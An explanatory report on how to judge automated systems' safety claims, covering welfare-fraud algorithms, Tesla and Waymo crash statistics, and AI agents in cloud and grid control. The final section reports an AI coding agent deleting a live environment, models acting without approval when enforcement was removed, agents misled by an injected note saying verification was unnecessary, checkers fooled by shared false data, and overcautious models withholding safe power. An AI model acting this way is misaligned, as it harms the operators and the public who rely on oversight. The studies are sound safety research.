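It now appears that she hid A$500 of income in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she seems to have received A$200 too much each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly.

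The tax record cannot show the mistake, because a man who really earned A$500 every fortnight and concealed it during the second half of the year would have the same annual total. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or keep changing, so the rule was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

Charette reported in early 2018 that more than 20% of the notices were wrong or greatly overstated the debt, while the government insisted that the system was working as intended. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, the government conceded that averaged income was not a lawful basis for her debt. It stopped relying on averaging alone and promised refunds in 2020. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at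 about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before the launch, government lawyers had advised that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. The commission found that the proposal reached the cabinet without that warning. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

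The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Evidence from the royal commission led the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. That brings the agreed compensation to A$587 million, not counting refunds or legal costs.

### Who has to prove what

A benefit agency can make a person accused of fraud disprove the accusation, whereas police who stop a driver because of a misread number plate still have to show that the car is stolen. Steve Gray, who represented Michigan claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system "presumes that people commit fraud" and gave them little opportunity to explain.

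Asking claimants for information is reasonable in itself, because they know what they earned in a given week and an agency often doesn't. Claimants also have duties, such as keeping their address up to date. In the federal case, Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages, though by mistake, and Cahoo accepted that she had deleted emails from the agency.

The agency inferred guilt from unanswered questionnaires, but some people may not have answered because they had moved. The post office returned several letters to Mendyk as undeliverable, and the agency kept collecting. According to another opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Robodebt likewise asked people for payslips from years earlier. Centrelink's staff could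 previously request such records from employers, and the new scheme saved money largely by passing that work to recipients.

### The errors that nobody appeals

An agency that accuses someone of fraud may learn that it was wrong only if the person appeals, whereas a hospital eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis. Michigan counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that nobody appealed, so only about 7% of the total went through the appeals process. The later review reversed 70% of the unappealed findings, but an official who had assumed those findings were correct would have put the error rate at no more than about 7%.

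Michigan's auditor general found that, on appeal, judges upheld the unemployment agency's decisions in only 8% of fraud cases, compared with 21% of other disputes, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The remaining 92% included cases that judges dismissed or sent back, so it isn't an error rate.

The agency also had good reason to be cautious about these results, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which can make a system look worse than it is. Only a check of unappealed cases could show whether that had happened. When Michigan finally did one, it reversed 85% of the computer-only findings, which means the appeals had not been misleading. Checking a random sample of a few hundred unappealed cases in early 2014 would have revealed the problem before most of the bills went out.

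Missed deadlines can also make the errors permanent. Kohl, who ran a legal clinic for claimants, writes that the agency treats a finding as final after 30 days even if the claimant never received it, and that some people were still losing wages years later. The state's review should have caught such cases from the MiDAS period, but Kohl's account suggests it did not help everyone. Nobody measured how much real fraud MiDAS missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

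### Amsterdam tests its model and stops

Amsterdam began developing Smart Check to help choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. A person would investigate each flagged application, and the flag itself would not create a debt. The city already knew the risks of such systems from a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021, in which the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Smart Check in 2025.

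Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, Smart Check used machine learning. Its model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each input and adds these effects together, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them.

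The developers trained the model on the results of past investigations. This introduced a version of Michigan's feedback problem, because the city had no results for applicants whom caseworkers had never investigated. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the records would contain more of that group's mistakes and fewer of everyone else's.

The first version of the model did not use nationality, but in the city's tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which greatly reduced the difference. In 2023, the city ran the model on real applications and compared its choices with those of caseworkers. The model flagged more people but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Bias also returned, but now Dutch applicants and women were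 more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project later that year.

One could read Amsterdam's case as a success for testing. The city compared the model with its existing method, which Toronto failed to do with its beach forecasts, and accepted the result. It found the model's faults during a limited pilot, though a silent trial could have spared the people the model flagged an investigation. Michigan and Australia learned about their errors from courts, auditors and people in debt, after collecting money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

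The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check from the start. In its view, the project should never have begun, because scoring applicants treats people who ask for help as suspects, however accurate the score is. The money could have gone to helping applicants fill in their forms correctly.

The pilot does not settle that disagreement, because the model failed by the city's own criteria. If it had found more real problems with fewer investigations and no measurable bias, the first reading would have supported using it, and the council would still have objected. But caseworkers already choose whom to investigate, and their choices can be biased too. Rejecting the software leaves that system in place, and the city had examined it closely only to have something to compare the model with.

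## Driver assistance: Tesla's crash statistics and what would prove a car safe

Tesla's best-known safety claim compares groups of cars that differ in age, equipment and the roads they use, whereas Amsterdam compared its welfare model with caseworkers who handled the same kind of application. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, engaged, and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Those figures make FSD look eight times safer. Tesla's more detailed data, which measure the software and a human driver working together, support a ratio of about two.

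### Who is driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system. Its neural network steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, but the driver must always watch the road and take over when necessary. The car industry calls this Level 2 automation. *Article 39*, Tesla's dossier of evidence for European regulators, stresses that the level describes who is responsible for what, not how capable the software is. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, which drivers use mainly on highways.

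In a driverless service such as Waymo's robotaxis, the system must do all the driving, including stopping safely when it cannot continue. The service's crash record is therefore a far more direct measure of the system than the record of a car whose driver can correct the software.

### From eight times safer to about two

Tesla estimated the US average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car needed towing. The average car on North American roads is more than 12 years old, and many cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla says the most direct comparison is with its own cars driven manually. *Article 39* gives the figures for North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars in this comparison are Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking.

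| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collectors | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Manually driven Teslas had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas on FSD. Part of that difference comes from the roads. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where even manually driven Teslas crash about a fifth as often as on local streets. If the manual cars had kept their own collision rate on each type of road but driven FSD's mix of roads, their overall rate would have been:

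(0.213 × 0.631) + (0.459 × 0.105) + (0.760 × 0.221) + (0.999 × 0.043) ≈ 0.39

That is about twice the FSD rate of 0.20, so comparing Teslas on similar roads removes most of the eightfold advantage.

Halving major collisions would still be a large benefit, and the FSD rate is lower on every type of road, by 40% to 69%, so road type alone cannot explain the difference. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, and that its results are associations and do not prove that FSD caused the reduction. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes all Teslas with active safety features, so the manual cars may be older.

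Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, cites reports that the software turns off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Those difficult miles then count as manual driving. He adds that FSD owners may be more mature drivers who live in richer areas with better roads. He thinks a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla could settle much of this by giving FSD to randomly chosen owners and comparing their crash rate over all miles, including manual ones, with that of owners who were not chosen.

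Tesla replies that the size of the improvement is "clear and undeniable" despite these limits, and that the US average only reinforces the comparison between Teslas. Its advertising still relies on the US average. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that by October 2026 the claim had grown to nine times fewer major collisions. The headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure.

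### Which crashes count

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The US average instead counts vehicles in crashes that ended with a tow, which can happen without an airbag going off. The US figure therefore includes crashes that Tesla's would not, and Koopman found no correction for this.

Tesla defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds without setting off a restraint. The government data have no matching category, so Tesla took the ratio of minor to major collisions among its manually driven cars and applied it to other companies' cars. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions". If the comparison is with the US average, the claim about minor collisions assumes that other companies' cars have the same ratio as manually driven Teslas.

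Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was active in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses a 30-second window. Koopman expects the longer window to reveal more crashes in which FSD played a part, because a surprised driver can take more than five seconds to respond. It would also include some crashes that the driver caused after taking over, so the fairest window is probably somewhere in between.

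The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla does not publish a separate fatality rate. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Autopilot, told The Verge that FSD seems on the surface to be "performing fairly well", but that he has little faith in Tesla's numbers because of what he called the company's past deceptions.

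Tesla's older Autopilot reports disclosed even less. For the third quarter of 2025, the company claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Those reports did not give the number of crashes or miles, and they compared a system used mainly on highways with a federal average for all roads, as Electrek (2025) pointed out. The newer data are better because outsiders can at least redo the calculations.

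### The mistakes that a driver catches

Suppose that FSD makes a mistake every 50,000 miles that would cause a major collision, and that drivers catch 99 in every 100. The cars then have one major collision per 5 million miles, close to Tesla's published figure. Software that made such a mistake every 500,000 miles, with drivers who caught only nine in ten, would produce the same record. Without a driver, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second. (These numbers are invented.)

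Tesla accepts that drivers contribute to the low collision rates. *Article 39* lists their ability to take over as one of the reasons, and argues that judging FSD only by its manoeuvres would misrepresent how it achieves safety. That is a fair defence of a driver-assistance product, but it also means that billions of supervised miles provide little evidence of how the car would perform without supervision.

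Tesla's robotaxis offer more direct evidence, although critics have made unfair comparisons of their own. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for a human driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often. But robotaxi operators must report any contact that damages property, including scrapes too gentle to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Tesla's robotaxis also drive in a city, where crashes are more common than on highways.

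Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. By the end of September the fully driverless cars had driven nearly 2 million miles and had 24 reported crashes, by Motorhead's count. In five robotaxi crashes, some of them before January, a remote human operator was driving the car.

### Whether drivers pay attention

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as inadequate data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency also linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. It concluded that Autopilot let drivers hand over much of the driving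 but did too little to keep them engaged, a combination that invites automation bias.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough. In its dossier, Tesla offers evidence that drivers using FSD stay alert. On highways, its monitoring system detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. This only partly answers the concern about attention, because a driver who is awake can still be looking at a phone.

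In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided such a case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and struck a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It said it would appeal. The case also bears on the crash statistics because, as Koopman notes, Tesla had denied having a crash report that the car had sent to it.

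From May 2021, Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that these names were misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

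Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, claiming that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The suit had no reported outcome by late 2026. Tesla's current FSD page states that the features do not make the car autonomous or replace the driver.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating FSD in about 2.9 million cars over possible failures to obey traffic lights and stop signs. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths. These reports establish that a system was engaged, not that it caused the crash, and more driving on FSD would raise the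 count even if the software stayed equally safe. Redactions in the federal records make individual cases hard for outsiders to judge, and Koopman says no other company redacts as much as Tesla.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far a driverless car would have to travel to prove itself. Suppose it has a fatal failure at a rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − *r*, and its chance of completing *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for a small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate *r* would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − confidence gives:

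n = −ln(1 − confidence) / r

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109, where −ln(0.05) is about 3.0). If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

That would show only that the car is no deadlier than the average driver. Proving an improvement takes much longer, because the tester has to distinguish two rates that are close together. If a car's observed rate is lower than the human rate *r* by a fraction *d*, the distance needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

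n ≈ 1.645² × (1 − d) / (d² × r)

The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the car is safer. To show a 20% reduction in deaths, the formula gives 5 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 225 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At that distance, a car that really is 20% safer would still fail the test about half the time by chance. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 11 billion miles.

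More common events need far less driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure, to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a 20% reduction, with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
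| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before it went on sale. Fleets have grown greatly since 2016, but people still make large claims from short clean records. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the formula, that record shows with 95% confidence only that such incidents happen less than once per 127,000 miles. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", since several crashes involving its driverless cars had already been reported by then.

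A longer record without collisions can be useful evidence. Tesla reported no highway collisions in 26 million miles of supervised FSD driving in five European countries between April and July 2026, according to EVwire. The formula puts the true rate below one per 8.7 million miles, while manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles, or one per 3 million. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that wide, but easier trips, more careful drivers and drivers' interventions could explain some of it.

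### Waymo's comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

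The benchmark allows a much closer like-for-like comparison than Tesla's US average. Waymo's researchers started with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where its cars operate, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. These choices matter because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also counted the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. Counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are, because when two of them collide, both vehicles belong to the benchmark group, but usually only one vehicle in a Waymo crash is a Waymo.

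One adjustment favours Waymo. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to compensate. The adjustment is reasonable, but the estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main conclusion does not depend on it.

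The results vary considerably with the type of crash.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
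| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| After an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Waymo staff wrote the studies behind these figures. The most recent, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The larger totals come from the company's website, where Waymo applies the same methods. Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal identification number of each crash, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised this openness in a statement on Waymo's site but did not endorse the results.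 Koopman, who dismissed Tesla's report, calls Waymo's benchmark "much more nuanced".

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. One objection is that an average human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a robotaxi could beat it and still do worse than a sober person in a new car. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, tested part of this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers. Another objection is that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Empty trips would lower the number of injuries but not the number of crashes in which an airbag goes off, and those crashes were also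 82% less common.

Waymo's results apply to the cities and surface streets where it operates. None of those cities gets much snow, the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. The website also combines results from all software versions, so it cannot show whether the latest is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo judges that before each release, using internal tests and a safety case. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

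## AI agents with operating permissions in cloud services and electricity grids

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps by running commands and using other software. Agents that operate cloud services or electricity grids have no public record on the scale of the millions of miles of driving that Tesla and Waymo can cite. Publicly confirmed cases of an agent's own mistake bringing down physical infrastructure are rare, so the evidence is mainly one cloud outage, laboratory tests and official guidance.

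AI may have contributed to a run of US outages in November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day. Large banks and Microsoft's office services also failed. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards) reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested AI could be responsible, but it also attributes the grounding to unstable legacy equipment. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a more specific explanation that bank and National Security Agency sources gave Congress. AI models had found serious security flaws, and organisations rushed out more software patches at once than their systems could take. If so, people overloaded the systems, though the AI findings created the urgency. *AI is making critical infrastructure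 easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes how attackers also use AI against water and power utilities, but that is misuse of a working tool rather than an error by the AI.

### The Kiro outage

The best-documented case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report.

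The affected system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that the outage was in parts of mainland China. Amazon says it affected one of 39 regions, computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted the company about it. By that account, some customers couldn't check their spending for half a day, but their own websites and services were unaffected.

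Two safeguards should have prevented the deletion. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, according to the Financial Times text reproduced in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, and two people normally have to approve its changes. But Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, whose access was wider than intended.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same mistake, but that an AI agent made it in this case.

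Excessive access is dangerous whoever has it, as Amazon says, but the access settings explain only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why its solution to the problem was to delete it. A competent engineer might have done the same, but outsiders can't judge because, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the incident. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

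AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use, which is a sensible remedy under either explanation. Three employees told the Financial Times that an older Amazon assistant, Q Developer, was involved in a second, earlier outage, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

### How small errors add up

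An AI agent may take dozens of steps that depend on one another, whereas a sepsis alert makes one prediction at a time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, warns that errors can accumulate over these steps and that some actions are irreversible.

Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, mistakes are independent and one mistake spoils the task. The chance of completing 50 steps is:

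0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that is 99% accurate per step would fail about four in ten 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and correct mistakes. If the agent repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise to 99.9%, and it would complete about 95% of the tasks. However, this helps only with mistakes that can be undone, such as a faulty line of code, and not with a 13-hour outage.

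A high average can also hide the failures that matter most. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rare conditions, such as several disruptions at once, can account for most of the harm an autonomous system does. It cites a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, of software that could let cars pass stopped school buses. Such a fault would barely change a crash rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles.

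### Assistants for grid control rooms

The operator of a high-voltage grid has to keep every line within its limits, even if another line or a power station fails. Staff do this by watching measurements, simulating possible failures, switching lines and telling power stations to produce more or less. Developers are building language-model agents that can summarise alarms, run the simulations and propose or carry out some of these actions. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes this work as almost entirely experimental.

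Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built such an assistant for a digital twin (a computer model fed with measurements) of the Greek transmission grid. The language model only chooses which approved tool to run and with what settings. Conventional software does the calculations and inserts every number the operator sees. The operator must approve any action that would change something or send an alert, and each approval can be used only once, for that exact action. Under this design, Kiro's inherited permissions alone would not have allowed it to make changes.

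The researchers tested the assistant on 118 tasks, including some with hostile instructions or corrupted data. With its main model, it completed 93.7% of 590 runs. They also ran the tasks three times with each of four models. In those 1,416 runs, the assistant never bypassed an approval or broke the other safety rules. When they removed the software layer that enforces the rules, the main model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

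The 93.7% and the perfect safety record measure different things. The rules prevent unauthorised actions, but an operator could still approve a bad one. The 1,416 runs without a violation put the rate of rule-breaking below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driving. This limit applies only to situations like the 118 tested, because the runs repeat the same tasks.

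Another benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a harder search. The agent had to find the 20 most damaging double line failures on a standard 39-node test grid, but could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines. The researchers repeated the search under eight patterns of supply and demand. They also tried simple methods, including one that just checked the pairs of lines already carrying the heaviest loads.

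| Method | Share of the 20 worst failures found and reported |
|---|---|
| Heaviest-loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed best of the language models but much worse than the simple rule. Command-R found 13% of the worst failures but usually did not submit a report. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by adjusting the power stations, although they had a tool for it.

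GPT-5.5 did far better on Trashchenkov's benchmark, which has 41 kinds of short engineering problem, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling a battery. Using OpenAI's Codex software, it answered all 41 newly generated problems acceptably and 40 of them perfectly. An operator who saw only that score could badly overestimate how well the same model would search for dangerous failures. Scores also depended on the agent program used to run the model. GLM-4.6, a cheaper model, averaged 0.78 out of 1 with one program and 0.44 with another. The cheaper models made some severe mistakes, including a fault current a thousand times too small.

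Results can also vary from one run to the next. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) gave each of six models ten attempts at a study of whether a grid stays stable after a fault. Two models succeeded every time, three succeeded in seven to nine attempts, and one never did. Even ten successes out of ten are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would succeed in all ten attempts about one time in 18.

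These results date from June 2026, and newer models may score higher. An operator would still need to test the exact combination of model, software and task it planned to use.

### Why a second check may add little

A second system can check the first, but its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of dangerous actions. The chance that both miss one is the first checker's error rate multiplied by the second's error rate in the cases the first got wrong:

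- If their errors are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25%.
- If the second repeats half of the first's errors, 5% × 50% = 2.5%.

The checkers in both pairs have the same individual accuracy, but the second pair lets through ten times as many dangerous actions. If the second checker repeated every error the first one made, it would catch no additional dangerous actions.

Trashchenkov found a real example in his own benchmark, in a problem that asked which section of a power line had failed. Three agents gave the same correct answer, but the scoring program had a bug and marked them all wrong. Earlier checks had missed the bug because the reference solution used the same code.

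In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a checker that simulates each proposed grid action before deciding whether to allow it. A program imitating a compromised agent proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, and the checker blocked all of them. Rafy points out that this shows only that the checker follows its own rules, because the grid model it uses also determined which actions counted as unsafe. When Rafy set the lines' real capacity 20% below the capacity in the checker's records, the checker approved 30% of the unsafe actions.

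In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia makes the general argument that if an agent and its checker rely on the same measurements and records, their agreement is no evidence that those data are correct. Xia studied local grids with many solar panels. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its safe limit, so the operator caps how much each site may export. In the tests, an agent receives a request to raise the cap, and the checker simulates the effect before approving it.

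An attacker who controls the data from the solar sites can make the voltage look lower than it is. Software that looks for bad data compares measurements with one another, but few other sensors cover the same points, so the false readings barely stand out. Xia simulated 1,654 requests, all deliberately set close to the limit, on a standard test grid with 26 solar sites.

| Check before approval | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong wiring record | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
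|---|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same data, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the same solar sites | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Four independent meters and a small trial change | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Asking the solar sites again was useless because the attacker could send the same false answer. The independent check worked much better because it used customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control. It did less well when the grid's records put a solar site on the wrong one of three electrical phases, because the meter records contained the same mistake. It also rejected more than a fifth of safe requests, though these were all within 1% of the limit.

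How often the checker approved unsafe requests also depended on how it used the meters. It approved 32% of them when Xia blended the four readings into the overall estimate of the grid's state, and 8% when the readings could override that estimate. Both versions were set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

The independent check still used the solar sites' reported output to predict the rise in voltage, so when Xia let the attacker tailor the false data to the check, it approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia then changed the check to start from the caps the operator had set, which cut that share to 20%.

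Three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) faced 174 unsafe requests based on false solar data and caused no voltage violations. Xia had expected language-model agents to be fooled as easily as the ordinary checker. The models had access to the independent meters and usually read them without being told to. But they were overcautious, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that was safe to release.

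When Xia added a note saying that verification was unnecessary, however, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. Wrong wiring records led to five violations in 69 unsafe requests. The independent check would have stopped most of these. When Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet that check as a tool, requiring them to use it did not reduce violations, because they already used it almost every time and nearly all the remaining mistakes came from errors in the check itself. These are simulations by one researcher, but they suggest that better independent evidence can matter more than another rule telling an agent to check.

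### What operators have to do

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run facilities such as dams and water treatment plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, co-led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

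The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, but it allows other uses. The agencies advise operators to test a system away from live equipment first, to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to keep staff in practice at working without AI. They also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with how common real faults are, because when real faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as happens with sepsis alerts. Before buying AI, operators are advised to check whether an established method would do the job. The search for dangerous line failures supports that advice, since the simple rule beat every language model.

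Tests in other sectors support the agencies' caution about safety decisions. Xia cites NRT-Bench, in which researchers used a series of hostile messages to make teams of language-model operators lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room.

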